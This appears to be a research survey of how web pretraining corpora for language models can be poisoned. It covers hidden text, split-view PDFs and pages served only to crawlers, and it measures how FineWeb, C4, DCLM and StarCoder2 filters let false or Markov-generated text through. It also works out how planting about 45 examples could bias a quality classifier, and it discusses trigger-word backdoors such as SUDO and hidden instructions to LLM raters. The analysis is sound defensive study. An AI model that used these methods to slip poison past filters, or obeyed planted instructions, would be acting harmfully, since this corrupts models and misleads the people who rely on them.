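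They concede that a determined builder could strip out every known invisible character, or avoid the HTML by using optical character recognition (OCR) to read text from a picture of the page. They think both are unlikely, because OCR is expensive at this scale and a builder could more easily discard the marked texts. This argument is stronger for OCR than for stripping. Deleting a fixed list of characters takes one pass over the text and little computation, though it requires some care because Persian, several Indian scripts and many emoji use zero-width characters legitimately. Hidden words are much harder to remove after extraction, when nothing marks them as different from the rest of the text, but they gave weaker protection in most tests.

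An attacker would prefer hidden words to invisible characters, because hidden words can carry a complete false claim into a corpus. Invisible characters are useful mainly as triggers or for breaking up words.

### Pages made only for crawlers

A server can also send crawlers a different page from the one it sends readers. It can recognise many crawlers by the name they send with each request. Iocaine sits in front of a website, sends its generated pages to crawlers that match its rules and lets other visitors through to the real site. Poison Fountain's developer publishes settings that make common web servers send crawlers its feed in the same way.

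The clearest evidence that such text enters the raw material of training corpora comes from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, one for documentation and one for hosting code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 4,353 distinct documents of tool output from these sites in Common Crawl, almost eight times the 564 in its main count, which included only sites that people had disclosed on Reddit.

A pipeline that uses Trafilatura would drop most of these pages, because Iocaine writes no paragraphs. A server that sent crawlers ordinary prose would avoid this problem. But the attacker must control the server, and a crawler can pose as a normal browser. The method therefore suits someone who owns a site better than someone who wants to place text on many other people's sites.

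### Fonts and PDF files

Experiments with deceptive fonts and PDF files have mostly targeted chatbots that read a page or document while answering a user. They show that a program can extract different text from what a person sees, but they do not show that this has affected a pretraining corpus.

A computer stores each character as a number, and a font links that number to a drawing called a glyph. An attacker can supply a font with altered links, so that the number for "3" appears as an "a". With enough of these changes, the screen can show a harmless sentence while the file stores a different one. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used such fonts to hide instructions in web pages and PDF files. Chatbots followed an instruction to pass on a company slogan in 70% of attempts with PDF files and 47% with web pages. For political messages, the rates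 were 63% and 20%.

These figures depend on both whether the hidden text reached the model and whether the model followed it. A corpus attack would need only the first. In principle, the trick should work on an extractor that takes characters from HTML, because such an extractor never reads the font.

PDF files have more such weaknesses because they keep appearance and text largely separate. The file specifies where to draw each glyph, and it can separately record which characters the glyphs stand for. This character information helps with searching, copying and screen readers, but the standard does not require the extracted text to match the drawn page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, call a file that exploits this a split-view PDF.

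To search for weaknesses, Liu and Ming used a language model to suggest possible conflicts from a machine-readable description of the PDF standard, and a program turned these into 532 groups of test files. They ran the files through open-source PDF tools and found that the picture or the text differed between tools in 154 groups, and the extracted text differed in 72. They then merged groups with the same cause and built a one-page test file for each cause. They counted a case only if the visible page stayed stable while at least one tool extracted something different from it. This left 25 confirmed gaps, 14 of which had no direct counterpart in earlier attacks on language models.

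| Type of gap | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | The file declares different text for the characters on the page |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that is transparent, tiny, covered or outside the page |
| Reading order | 3 | The file stores visible text in a different order from the layout, such as column by column instead of row by row |
| Font decoding | 8 | The font's information is incomplete or misleading, and tools guess the characters differently |

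Only the second type needs any hidden text, so a filter that searches for invisible words cannot stop the other 14 gaps.

Liu and Ming then tested 16 PDF tools, and none was immune:

| Gaps that affected the tool | Tools |
|---|---|
| 20 to 22 | PDFium, PyPDF |
| 15 to 19 | MuPDF, PDF Expert, Docling, PDFBox, Poppler, PDFMiner, Unstructured, Foxit, PDF.js |
| 9 to 12 | Xpdf, Ghostscript, OpenDataLoader, LlamaParse, Adobe Acrobat |

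A tool can have a low count without extracting the right text. Acrobat exported no usable text from several of the files, and Liu and Ming counted this as an error rather than a gap. OpenDataLoader's filters for hidden text caught only some of the hiding methods.

Liu and Ming submitted PDF files to seven commercial language-model services through the services' official APIs, and each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the gaps. A corpus builder who extracts PDF text with one of the affected libraries would be vulnerable to that library's gaps. The attack would still have to pass the builder's other filters, which these experiments did not include.

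### Comparing the rendered page with the extracted text

A builder could render each document as an image, run OCR on it and compare the result with the extracted text. A large difference would reveal hidden paragraphs, altered fonts and most of the PDF tricks. The builder could instead train on the OCR text, which leaves out anything a reader could not see.

Liu and Ming's tests of Gemini's web chat suggest that reading pictures of the pages works as a defence, as long as the service does it for every document. None of the 25 gaps succeeded with files of 1, 40 or 80 pages, as one would expect if the service reads pictures of those pages. In a 120-page file with the attack on the last page, 21 gaps succeeded. The service had apparently switched to text extraction for long files, perhaps to save money, without any notice to the user.

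Rendering a PDF and reading it with OCR took more than 20 seconds per file on average in Liu and Ming's tests, so a million files would occupy a machine like theirs for over 230 days. Their own scanner looks for suspicious structures inside the file instead of comparing two versions of the text. It needed less than 0.3 seconds per file, or under four days for the million. It recognised all 25 test files, but its rules were based on the same gaps those files use, so this is little evidence that it would catch new tricks. It also gave a high-confidence warning about font decoding for 6.8% of 4,722 ordinary academic papers, which a corpus builder would want to keep.

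Checking web pages after deduplication instead of before can reduce the machine time needed. If rendering and reading a page took one second, checking the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3 started from would take about 8,000 years of machine time. Checking the 9.7 billion left after deduplication would take about 300 years, or 11 days on a cluster of 10,000 machines. Checking only a sample of pages from each site could reduce the time further.

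An archived page can be hard to render as readers saw it, because the HTML file alone may lack the style sheets, fonts and scripts that determined its appearance, and fetching them later may produce a different page. A server that sends special pages to crawlers can also send them to the checking program, so the picture and the extracted text will agree. Collapsed menus and other harmless hidden elements would cause false alarms. If a builder trained on the OCR text, that text would include the adverts shown in the pictures, giving advertisers a route into the corpus that Graf and colleagues found closed.

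## Do text filters recognise poisoned documents?

After extraction, a filter can examine only the text of a page. Suppose somebody rewrites the bicycle post to say that both pedals tighten clockwise. The left pedal has a reversed thread, so turning it clockwise unscrews it. But most filters measure only properties such as length, punctuation and vocabulary, which are almost the same in the false version as in a correct one.

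### What the filters measure

Many of the heuristic rules in use today come from two older projects, the C4 dataset and DeepMind's language model Gopher. C4's builders wrote their rules because most of the text from Common Crawl was gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus and error messages, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) summarises these rules, which also drop any page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. Gopher's rules come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021). FineWeb's pipeline combines Gopher's rules with most of C4's and three of its own.

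| Origin | Property | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Line endings | Delete every line that does not end in a punctuation mark |
| C4 | Length | Keep pages with at least five sentences |
| Gopher | Length | Keep documents of 50 to 100,000 words |
| Gopher | Letters | At least 80% of words must contain a letter |
| Gopher | Symbols | At most one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words |
| Gopher | Common words | The text must contain at least two of eight words such as "the", "of" and "with" |
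| FineWeb | Line endings | More than 12% of lines must end in punctuation |
| FineWeb | Short lines | Fewer than 67% of lines may be shorter than 30 characters |
| FineWeb | Repetition | Repeated lines must hold less than 10% of the characters |

Builders still use the Gopher rules. *FLUX* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that keeps the 80% threshold for words with letters.

*The FineWeb Datasets* explains how FineWeb's builders chose their own three filtering rules. They compared more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, derived 16 candidate rules from the differences, and trained small models to test them. The chosen rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. This procedure finds rules against common kinds of junk, but it can't find a rule against a few hundred false documents, because they would hardly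 affect the benchmark score.

Heuristic filters miss even some common junk. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, notes that they let through grammatical but worthless text, such as gambling pages and advertising.

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from the start and gives each token *w<sub>i</sub>* a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

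perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w<sub>i</sub>* | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) )

A perplexity of 31 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 31 equally likely tokens. CC-100, another web corpus, includes only text that had a low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. Filtering this way removes incoherent text but does little against the false pedal instructions, because "clockwise" is at least as predictable there as "anticlockwise".

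Quality classifiers score documents by how closely they resemble a reference corpus, and builders usually keep the highest-scoring ones, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, the main corpus of *DataComp-LM*, bases its scores on single words and pairs of adjacent words. Its reference corpus, like Olmo 3's, contains instructions with answers and simple explanations from a forum. Replacing "anticlockwise" with "clockwise" changes one word and two pairs in a post of several hundred words, so the score barely changes. The text's format can affect the score more. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines odd cases and suggests that this classifier may have learned to treat news articles and other text that does not answer a question as low quality.

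FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus drawn from FineWeb, uses a different kind of classifier. Its builders had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and kept the pages it scored at least 3. Llama 3 might detect a false statement while rating a page, but its task was to judge whether the page would be useful for teaching at school level.

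Filters for program code are equally superficial. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes the pipeline for the code model StarCoder2, which removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines, files with too few letters and digits, and files made up mostly of encoded data. For one source, notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle, the builders also removed files with syntax errors. A syntax check tests only whether a program follows the grammar of its language, so a program that adds where it should subtract still passes. The builders came closest to checking correctness with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, by keeping only those that somebody had approved or merged.

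### Three tools and four pipelines

*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested text filters on the output of Poison Fountain and of the crawler traps Nepenthes and Iocaine. Poison Fountain became public in January 2026, and its stated aim was to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, thought it remained to be seen whether AI companies could easily filter its output out of their data. For the test, the researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Of these, 968 were text and 1,003 were code, and they set aside the other 29.

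Nepenthes generates text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what followed the preceding words in a source text. Short stretches look normal, but the whole makes no sense (e.g. "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas"). The researchers used Nepenthes to generate 2,000 pages from old books and 2,000 from web text. They also ran Iocaine to generate 2,000 more.

The comparison documents were 1,904 pages drawn at random from Common Crawl, 2,000 source files from 104 GitHub projects, and 2,000 documents each from FineWeb, The Stack (a curated collection of code) and the technical documentation of seven open-source projects.

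They then rebuilt the published pipelines of FineWeb, C4, DCLM-Baseline and StarCoder2 using filter code that FineWeb's builders had released. The copies are approximate. The rebuilt FineWeb pipeline, for example, dropped 15% of the documents the original had accepted.

Three annotators read 322 documents from Poison Fountain to find out how many were faulty. They looked for nonexistent or misused functions, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 109 of 164 code documents (66.5%) and 110 of 158 text documents (69.6%), and agreed almost perfectly on which documents were defective.

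### Faulty code

The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of the raw GitHub files and 95.3% of The Stack. Filtering reduced the defective share of the audited code only from 66.5% to 65.2%, so the pipeline barely separated faulty files from sound ones.

One of the faulty files, written in the programming language Swift, is supposed to save a list if the list exists and an empty value if it doesn't. The two branches are swapped, so the program discards the list when it exists. Every function in the file is real and the syntax is correct, so a person must understand what the program is for to see the mistake.

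Simple automatic checks would not have helped much either. A syntax check would have passed 99.7% of the Poison Fountain code. A check for imported libraries that cannot be found would have flagged 3.0% of the poisoned files and 10.0% of the real files from The Stack. Among Python files that use the standard library, 3.4% of the poisoned files and 3.8% of the real files referred to something the library does not contain.

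The annotators read only Poison Fountain's output. Ordinary GitHub code also has bugs, and without a defect rate for it to compare with the 66.5%, we don't know how much worse the poisoned code is than what models already learn from. The test also assumes that the code reaches a public repository, because StarCoder2's builders collected files from repositories, not web pages. A tool called Slopinator already packages poisoned code as projects and uploads them to GitHub, though the researchers did not use it.

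Some pipelines newer than StarCoder2 (2024) check more than line lengths and character counts. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes learned models that assess a file's role and the quality of its code, and a rule that ranks near-duplicates by the popularity of their repositories. These additional checks might therefore catch some of Poison Fountain's code, but nobody has yet published a test of this.

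### False text

The three text pipelines gave very different results for the same documents:

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
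| FineWeb documents | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived the FineWeb and C4 pipelines more often than raw web pages did, mostly because both pipelines discard non-English pages and only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. Among raw pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. FineWeb removed poisoned text considerably more often than it removed these pages, and C4 removed it slightly less often.

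FineWeb does better mainly because of one Gopher rule, which requires at least 80% of words to contain a letter and does not detect errors. This rule accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Most of this text imitates technical documentation, which contains many standalone numbers and symbols. Real documentation fails the same rule. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of it, compared with 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text in the same style.

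An attacker could avoid this rule by writing in another style. In a sample of 50 Poison Fountain texts, 41 were documentation and seven were news. If that sample is typical, about two-thirds of the texts that were not documentation must have survived for the overall survival rate to reach 13.0%. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that false news stories would survive far more often than the overall rate. There is also no sign that the surviving texts were more accurate. Of the 27 audited texts that passed FineWeb's pipeline, 23 were defective.

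DCLM-Baseline kept only 0.1% of the poisoned documents, but it also kept only 0.2% of real documentation and 1.2% of FineWeb's documents, so the low figure does not show that it is an effective defence. Its quality classifier was not responsible for removing the poisoned text. When the researchers applied the classifier directly, it placed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

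A perplexity filter would also have favoured the poisoned text, because it was more predictable than the real text. The median perplexity was 31 for Poison Fountain and 42 for FineWeb. One poisoned document contained the scrambled phrase "serves success, your not your comfort", but perplexity is averaged over the whole text, and the rest was fluent enough for the document to pass.

The filters were better at removing the crawler traps' output. Gopher's quality rules accepted only 36.3% of Iocaine's pages, compared with 98.3% of real web text. Nepenthes' pages passed nearly all of these rules because its generator copies the word lengths and common words of real prose. FineWeb's own quality rules, C4's punctuation rule and DCLM-Baseline's classifier each still removed most of Nepenthes' output.

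Varied vocabulary doesn't show that a text makes sense, either. On a standard measure of variety, the two versions of Nepenthes scored 135 and 187, while FineWeb scored 91. People writing about a subject have to repeat words, which the generator rarely does.

### The page-format test

Nepenthes' low survival rate doesn't show that pipelines can detect nonsense. A blogger's home-made trap also produced Markov text, but 69.1% of its documents survived FineWeb's pipeline and 63.6% survived C4's. These rates come from only 55 distinct documents, but the difference from Nepenthes is large enough that something other than the lack of meaning must explain it.

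The researchers recreated the format of the blogger's pages and filled it with their own Markov text, based on nineteenth-century scientific prose. They then changed one feature of the page at a time.

| Page format | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt page, unchanged | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the end of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
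| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No common words such as "the" | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |

The pages in the first two rows contain the same kind of nonsense, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share that survived FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%, which is higher than the share for documents from FineWeb itself. This is probably because FineWeb requires more than 12% of lines to end in punctuation. A paragraph usually becomes one line after extraction, so one full stop per paragraph is enough to meet that requirement.

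The other changes also correspond to specific filter rules. Extra symbols and missing common words violate Gopher's rules, which FineWeb's pipeline applies but C4's doesn't. Shorter paragraphs probably violate FineWeb's limit on short lines.

The FineWeb result does not depend on the old source text, because FineWeb also kept 96.7% of Markov text based on modern web pages. The C4 and DCLM-Baseline results are less general. C4's list of obscene words rejected about half of the pages because the scientific prose discusses sexual selection, and a trap built from different books might avoid this. DCLM-Baseline's classifier rejected every page in the original format but accepted a few with shorter paragraphs.

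An attacker who knows a text filter's rules can satisfy them without making the text any truer or more sensible. Even an attacker who doesn't know the rules can satisfy most of them by writing normal paragraphs.

### Why a classifier can prefer poisoned text

FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb's documents. The researchers think this is because the classifier rewards educational value and most of the poisoned text looks like technical documentation. An explanation of how to use a software library resembles teaching material even if the library doesn't work that way.

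The difference is small, and both averages are far below the score of 3 that a page needs to enter FineWeb-Edu. The result shows that the classifier does not penalise false documentation, but it does not show that FineWeb-Edu would accept much of it.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, provide stronger evidence that style affects these scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose by about 0.4. At a cutoff of 3, each of the three classifiers rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for roughly 5 to 7% of the documents.

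Part of the increase could be deserved, since a well-organised explanation teaches better than a messy one. The rewriting model may also have altered some of the content by mistake. But the authors found that the ratings used to train such classifiers are too high. They asked people to apply the same criteria to 100 of the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting. The human ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's.

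DCLM-Baseline's classifier scored 89.7% of Iocaine's pages above its cutoff, although they contain no article at all. In the full pipeline, none of these pages reached the classifier, because the language filter removed 93.9% and Gopher's rules removed the rest. A builder who replaced the older rules with this classifier alone would lose that protection.

### Published attacks and their clean originals

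Poison Fountain's developer has not shown that the tool's output harms a model, so the researchers also tested three published attacks that change how models behave. The first adds a rare word to film reviews so that a model misjudges their sentiment when the word appears. TrojanPuzzle makes a coding assistant suggest insecure code. SUDO poisons the data used to teach a chatbot which answers people prefer, so that the chatbot complies with harmful requests containing a trigger.

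Each poisoned document had a clean original, and the table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned version survived than the original did. A negative number means it survived less often.

| Attack | Pairs | Separate filters, one after another | Published pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 445 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 180 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | 2,000 | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

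The filters' acceptance rates for poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than 6.4 points, and sometimes the filters accepted poisoned documents more often. SUDO replaces short refusals with longer, fluent answers, which are more likely to pass a minimum-length filter. Gopher's rules showed a larger difference when tested alone. They accepted TrojanPuzzle's poisoned files 8.3 to 10.0 points more often than the clean ones, because the added material made short files longer.

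The 3.4-point loss for the film reviews came entirely from the perplexity filter, because the rare trigger word raised the reviews' perplexity. The published pipelines, which lack such a filter, showed no difference between clean and poisoned reviews. This is weak evidence, because most of these reviews are single sentences, and rules that require 50 words or five sentences would remove both versions.

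The attacks were also designed for other kinds of training, such as fine-tuning a classifier or teaching a chatbot preferences. The comparison shows that these filters barely react to poison that works in those settings, but it leaves open whether the same documents would affect a model if an attacker scattered them through a web corpus.

### Commercial pipelines

All four pipelines in the experiment are public. Commercial laboratories rarely publish theirs, so the survival rates do not apply directly to commercial pipelines. A laboratory that judged text only by the same surface rules would have the same weakness, but its thresholds and choice of sources could produce very different rates.

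Reflection has described part of the pipeline it used in November 2026. For each web page, the pipeline records DCLM's quality score, the share of curly brackets, the number of blocked terms, the share of common words, and the share of words without a letter, which the company keeps for older filters. So at least one current commercial pipeline still computes many of the measurements in these experiments. But it also records a quality rating from Reflection's own classifier, and nobody outside the company has measured how that classifier would rate Poison Fountain's text.

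The survival rates may also go out of date. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of its generator between February and June 2026, and a new version could pass more or fewer filters. The researchers did not train a model on any of the tools' output, so the effect of the surviving documents on a model is unknown.

A laboratory could also have a language model check each document for errors. The researchers tried this with six models, giving them the human annotators' definitions. They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model, a version of Kimi K2 from September 2025, scored 0.57 and the worst 0.16. Three models flagged about the right share of documents as defective, but too often the wrong ones. They did better on invented functions and false facts, which they could check in a single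 line, than on errors that required them to follow the whole document. None of the six was a frontier model when the study appeared, so these scores are a poor guide to what a laboratory could achieve with its best model.

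## Can an attacker change what a quality classifier regards as good text?

An attacker can get a single document past a quality classifier by rewriting it until it scores well, but one who altered the classifier's reference corpus could raise the score of every page with a chosen feature, including pages that other people wrote. A small set of examples can determine which pages are kept from a much larger pool. *DataComp-LM* trained its classifier on only 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half ordinary web text, and kept the top-scoring 10% of its pool. *Olmo 3* also uses the score to set how often a page appears in the training mix. In one example, it discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times.

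The choice of examples used to teach a classifier what good text looks like makes a large difference even without an attacker. *DataComp-LM* tried several sets of examples on the same pool of documents and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. The average benchmark score was 41.0 with the examples it finally chose, but 35.7 with Wikipedia. The choice can also unintentionally favour certain kinds of text. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English-French language models, placed benchmark questions in a large web corpus and scored everything with DataComp-LM's classifier. The questions ranked so high that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a model about 20 times as likely to train on them.

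### Who can write to the reference corpus

OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3 took its good examples from WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to), Wikipedia and a collection of books, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *The Pile* (2021) used only OpenWebText2, a public counterpart of WebText, for this purpose. *CCNet* (2019) instead measures each page's perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that the good examples for Meta's first LLaMA model were pages that Wikipedia cites.

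DataComp-LM took half of its examples, 100,000, from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as a synthetic set of instructions and answers. The other half came from Reddit's ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a forum for simple explanations. Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, uses both sources and adds two sets of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat.

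The last column of the table gives the year the reference data, or the work that used it, came out. The actual cutoff may be earlier.

| Corpus or model | Good examples | Who could influence them | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCNet | Wikipedia | Wikipedia editors | 2019 |
| GPT-3 | WebText, Wikipedia, books | Reddit users, owners of linked pages, Wikipedia editors | 2020 |
| LLaMA | Pages cited by Wikipedia | Wikipedia editors, owners of cited pages | 2023 |
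| DataComp-LM | OpenHermes 2.5, ELI5 | OpenHermes' compiler and suppliers, Reddit users | 2024 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages rated by Llama 3 | Owners of rated pages, the rater's developer | 2024 |
| Dolma 3 | As DataComp-LM, plus UltraChat and WildChat | Also people whose chats WildChat contains | 2024 |

ELI5 was probably among the easiest of these sources for an attacker to add text to. DataComp-LM's builders joined each question to its top-scoring answer, and kept only questions with a score of at least 0, at least three comments, and a top comment scoring 5 or more. A few cooperating accounts could meet these conditions. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) remarks, but does not demonstrate, that someone with a small number of Reddit accounts can easily add text to training sets drawn from the site.

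Wikipedia's editors undo bad changes, but a change only has to last until somebody copies the site. By the earlier estimate, an attacker could alter far more of Wikipedia this way than the attack described below requires.

### From words to a score

DataComp-LM and Dolma 3 use fastText, a simple and very fast text classifier. It assigns a list of numbers, called a vector, to every word. DataComp-LM's version also assigns one to every pair of adjacent words. To score a document, fastText averages the vectors of all the words and pairs in it and converts the average into a probability for each class. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) shows that the vectors can be much shorter without any loss of accuracy. For two classes, one number per word or pair is enough. If a document has *n* words and pairs with values *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v<sub>n</sub>*, the calculation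 is

*z* = (*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here *z* is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the document belongs with the good examples. During training, fastText adjusts the values until good examples tend to score high and ordinary ones low, so words and pairs that are more common in the good examples tend to get positive values.

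*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* explains that an ideal classifier would rank a document by how likely it is in the reference corpus of good examples divided by how likely it is among ordinary examples, rather than by the first likelihood alone. A feature that is rare everywhere can therefore count heavily if most of its few appearances are in good examples.

Here is a toy example with invented numbers. A company sells "Zanditt pedals" and wants pages that mention them to score well. The phrase occurs in 50 of 200,000 good examples and 5 of 200,000 ordinary ones. If the phrase is the only evidence, the log-odds are

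ln( (50 / 200,000) / (5 / 200,000) ) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

The phrase raises the odds that a text belongs with the good examples from even to ten to one, a probability of about 91%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used a cutoff of 0.033 with DataComp-LM's classifier. A gain of 2.3 in log-odds would lift a page from a score of 0.0034 to that cutoff.

Now suppose that the phrase originally occurred in five examples of each kind, so that it favoured neither. The company would have to replace only 45 good examples, or 0.02% of them, with texts that contain the phrase. The same effort achieves almost nothing for a common phrase:

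| Examples of each kind with the phrase at first | Log-odds after adding 45 good ones | Good examples to add for log-odds of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 45 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 4,500 |
| 20,000 | 0.002 | 180,000 |

In the last row, every good example would have to contain the phrase. An attacker can therefore make the classifier treat a made-up brand as a sign of good text far more easily than a common word such as "bicycle".

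*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* lists about 325,000 threads in its ELI5 set. If DataComp-LM drew its ELI5 examples at random from a set of that size, each thread had a 31% chance of selection, and the company would have needed to plant about 150 threads to get 45 into the reference corpus.

A mention of the phrase would have a weaker effect on a real fastText classifier than in the toy example, because fastText averages over the whole document. A 300-word page has 599 words and adjacent word pairs, so a single mention contributes 1/599 of the phrase's value. The company would have to repeat the phrase, keep its pages short, or hope that training gives the phrase a very large value.

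The way a classifier stores word pairs can also weaken the effect. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), the original fastText paper, assigns word pairs to 10 million slots, and unrelated pairs in the same slot share a value. Some builders ignore very rare words. The mathematics and code filters in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) ignore words that appear fewer than 10 times, but 45 planted examples would exceed that threshold.

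### Evidence from other text classifiers

No one appears to have published a demonstration of the complete attack, in which an attacker poisons the reference corpus of a pretraining quality classifier and the effect on the filtered data is measured. The closest evidence comes from spam filters and sentiment classifiers.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. When there is as much spam as legitimate mail, a word's basic score is the fraction of messages containing it that are spam, which is close to the comparison in the toy example. The researchers wrote attack messages containing nearly 100,000 English words and trained the filter on them as spam, which raised the spam scores of ordinary words. With 101 attack messages added to 10,000 normal ones,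 the filter blocked so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using it.

The 1% figure understates the amount of poison because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of messages, they contained about seven times as many words and symbols as all the original mail combined. In a second attack, the researchers tried to block one particular email by guessing some of its words. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targeted emails.

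Both attacks made the filter reject good messages, whereas the pedal company wants its pages accepted. Nelson and colleagues assumed that attack messages are always labelled as spam. They noted that attack messages labelled as legitimate could enable stronger attacks, but did not test any. An attacker who placed text in a source used for a reference corpus would have this stronger position, because the corpus's builders label everything they take from a source as good.

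*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) tested whether poisoned training data could make a sentiment classifier judge negative texts as positive when they contain a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film. Fifty poisoned examples containing the phrase were enough for a 100% success rate with each of three phrases. The researchers also used an automatic search to construct poisoned examples that never mention the phrase, so looking for the phrase in the training data would not find them.

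These experiments show that a few dozen labelled examples can change how a text classifier treats a chosen phrase. It is an inference that fastText would react as strongly when trained to recognise quality instead of sentiment. Nobody has shown that planted posts would reach a reference corpus unnoticed, or that the altered scores would let enough poisoned pages past the cutoff to affect a language model.

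### Ratings from a language model

FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from Llama 3's ratings of web pages, so an attacker could try to influence the rated pages or Llama 3 itself.

It is hard for an attacker to get pages into the rated sample if the builder chooses the sample at random. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier built from 600,000 random FineWeb documents that the language model Mixtral rated. The builders used 10,000 documents rated 4 or 5 as good examples and added 190,000 texts written by another version of Mixtral. If a builder drew 600,000 pages at random from a pool of 10 billion, an attacker would need to plant about 750,000 pages to get 45 into the sample, and only those with high ratings could become good examples.

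A planted page could also contain a hidden instruction telling the rater to give it full marks. Such instructions have worked on chatbots that read web pages, but those results do not show how often an instruction would change a rating, or whether a few changed ratings would affect the classifier trained on them.

An attacker can have more effect by targeting the rater, because its preferences affect every label. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that people gave lower educational ratings than a Llama model did, and concluded that many of the classifiers' faults come from the rater. Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in all 26 subject areas they examined. They rewrote the pages after the classifier had been trained, so they demonstrated a weakness inherited from the rater rather than a poisoning attack.

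An attacker could introduce a deliberate bias by the same route. Graf and colleagues planted text in pretraining data that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, and the resulting models showed the same preference. A rater with that preference might give higher marks to pages that praise Citroën, though Graf and colleagues did not test this. The preference faded when they trained the models to follow instructions, and the larger models kept less than 15% of it. This would help protect builders, because they use instruction-following models as raters.

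### What stands in the attacker's way

Most reference corpora are old copies, which is the best protection against this attack. An answer posted on ELI5 today cannot affect a classifier that learned from a copy made years ago. Builders also keep reusing the same material. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) again tried OpenHermes and ELI5 as its examples of good text. But any poison already in those copies would affect each new classifier trained on them.

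Reference corpora sometimes change. Dolma 3 added WildChat, which came out in 2024, and *Blu-WERP* also tested a classifier that used the highest-scoring pages of its own dataset as examples of good text, which lets recent web pages into the reference corpus. An attacker whose pages already score well could then influence the next classifier without access to Reddit, Wikipedia or any other outside source.

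Reference corpora are also small enough to inspect. At one minute per example, a person could read 200,000 good examples in about 3,300 hours, and a language model could do it much faster. But either could miss 45 correct, helpful answers that mention Zanditt pedals. A builder could instead list the words and word pairs with the highest values in the trained classifier and look for odd ones, although the list would also include many harmless phrases.

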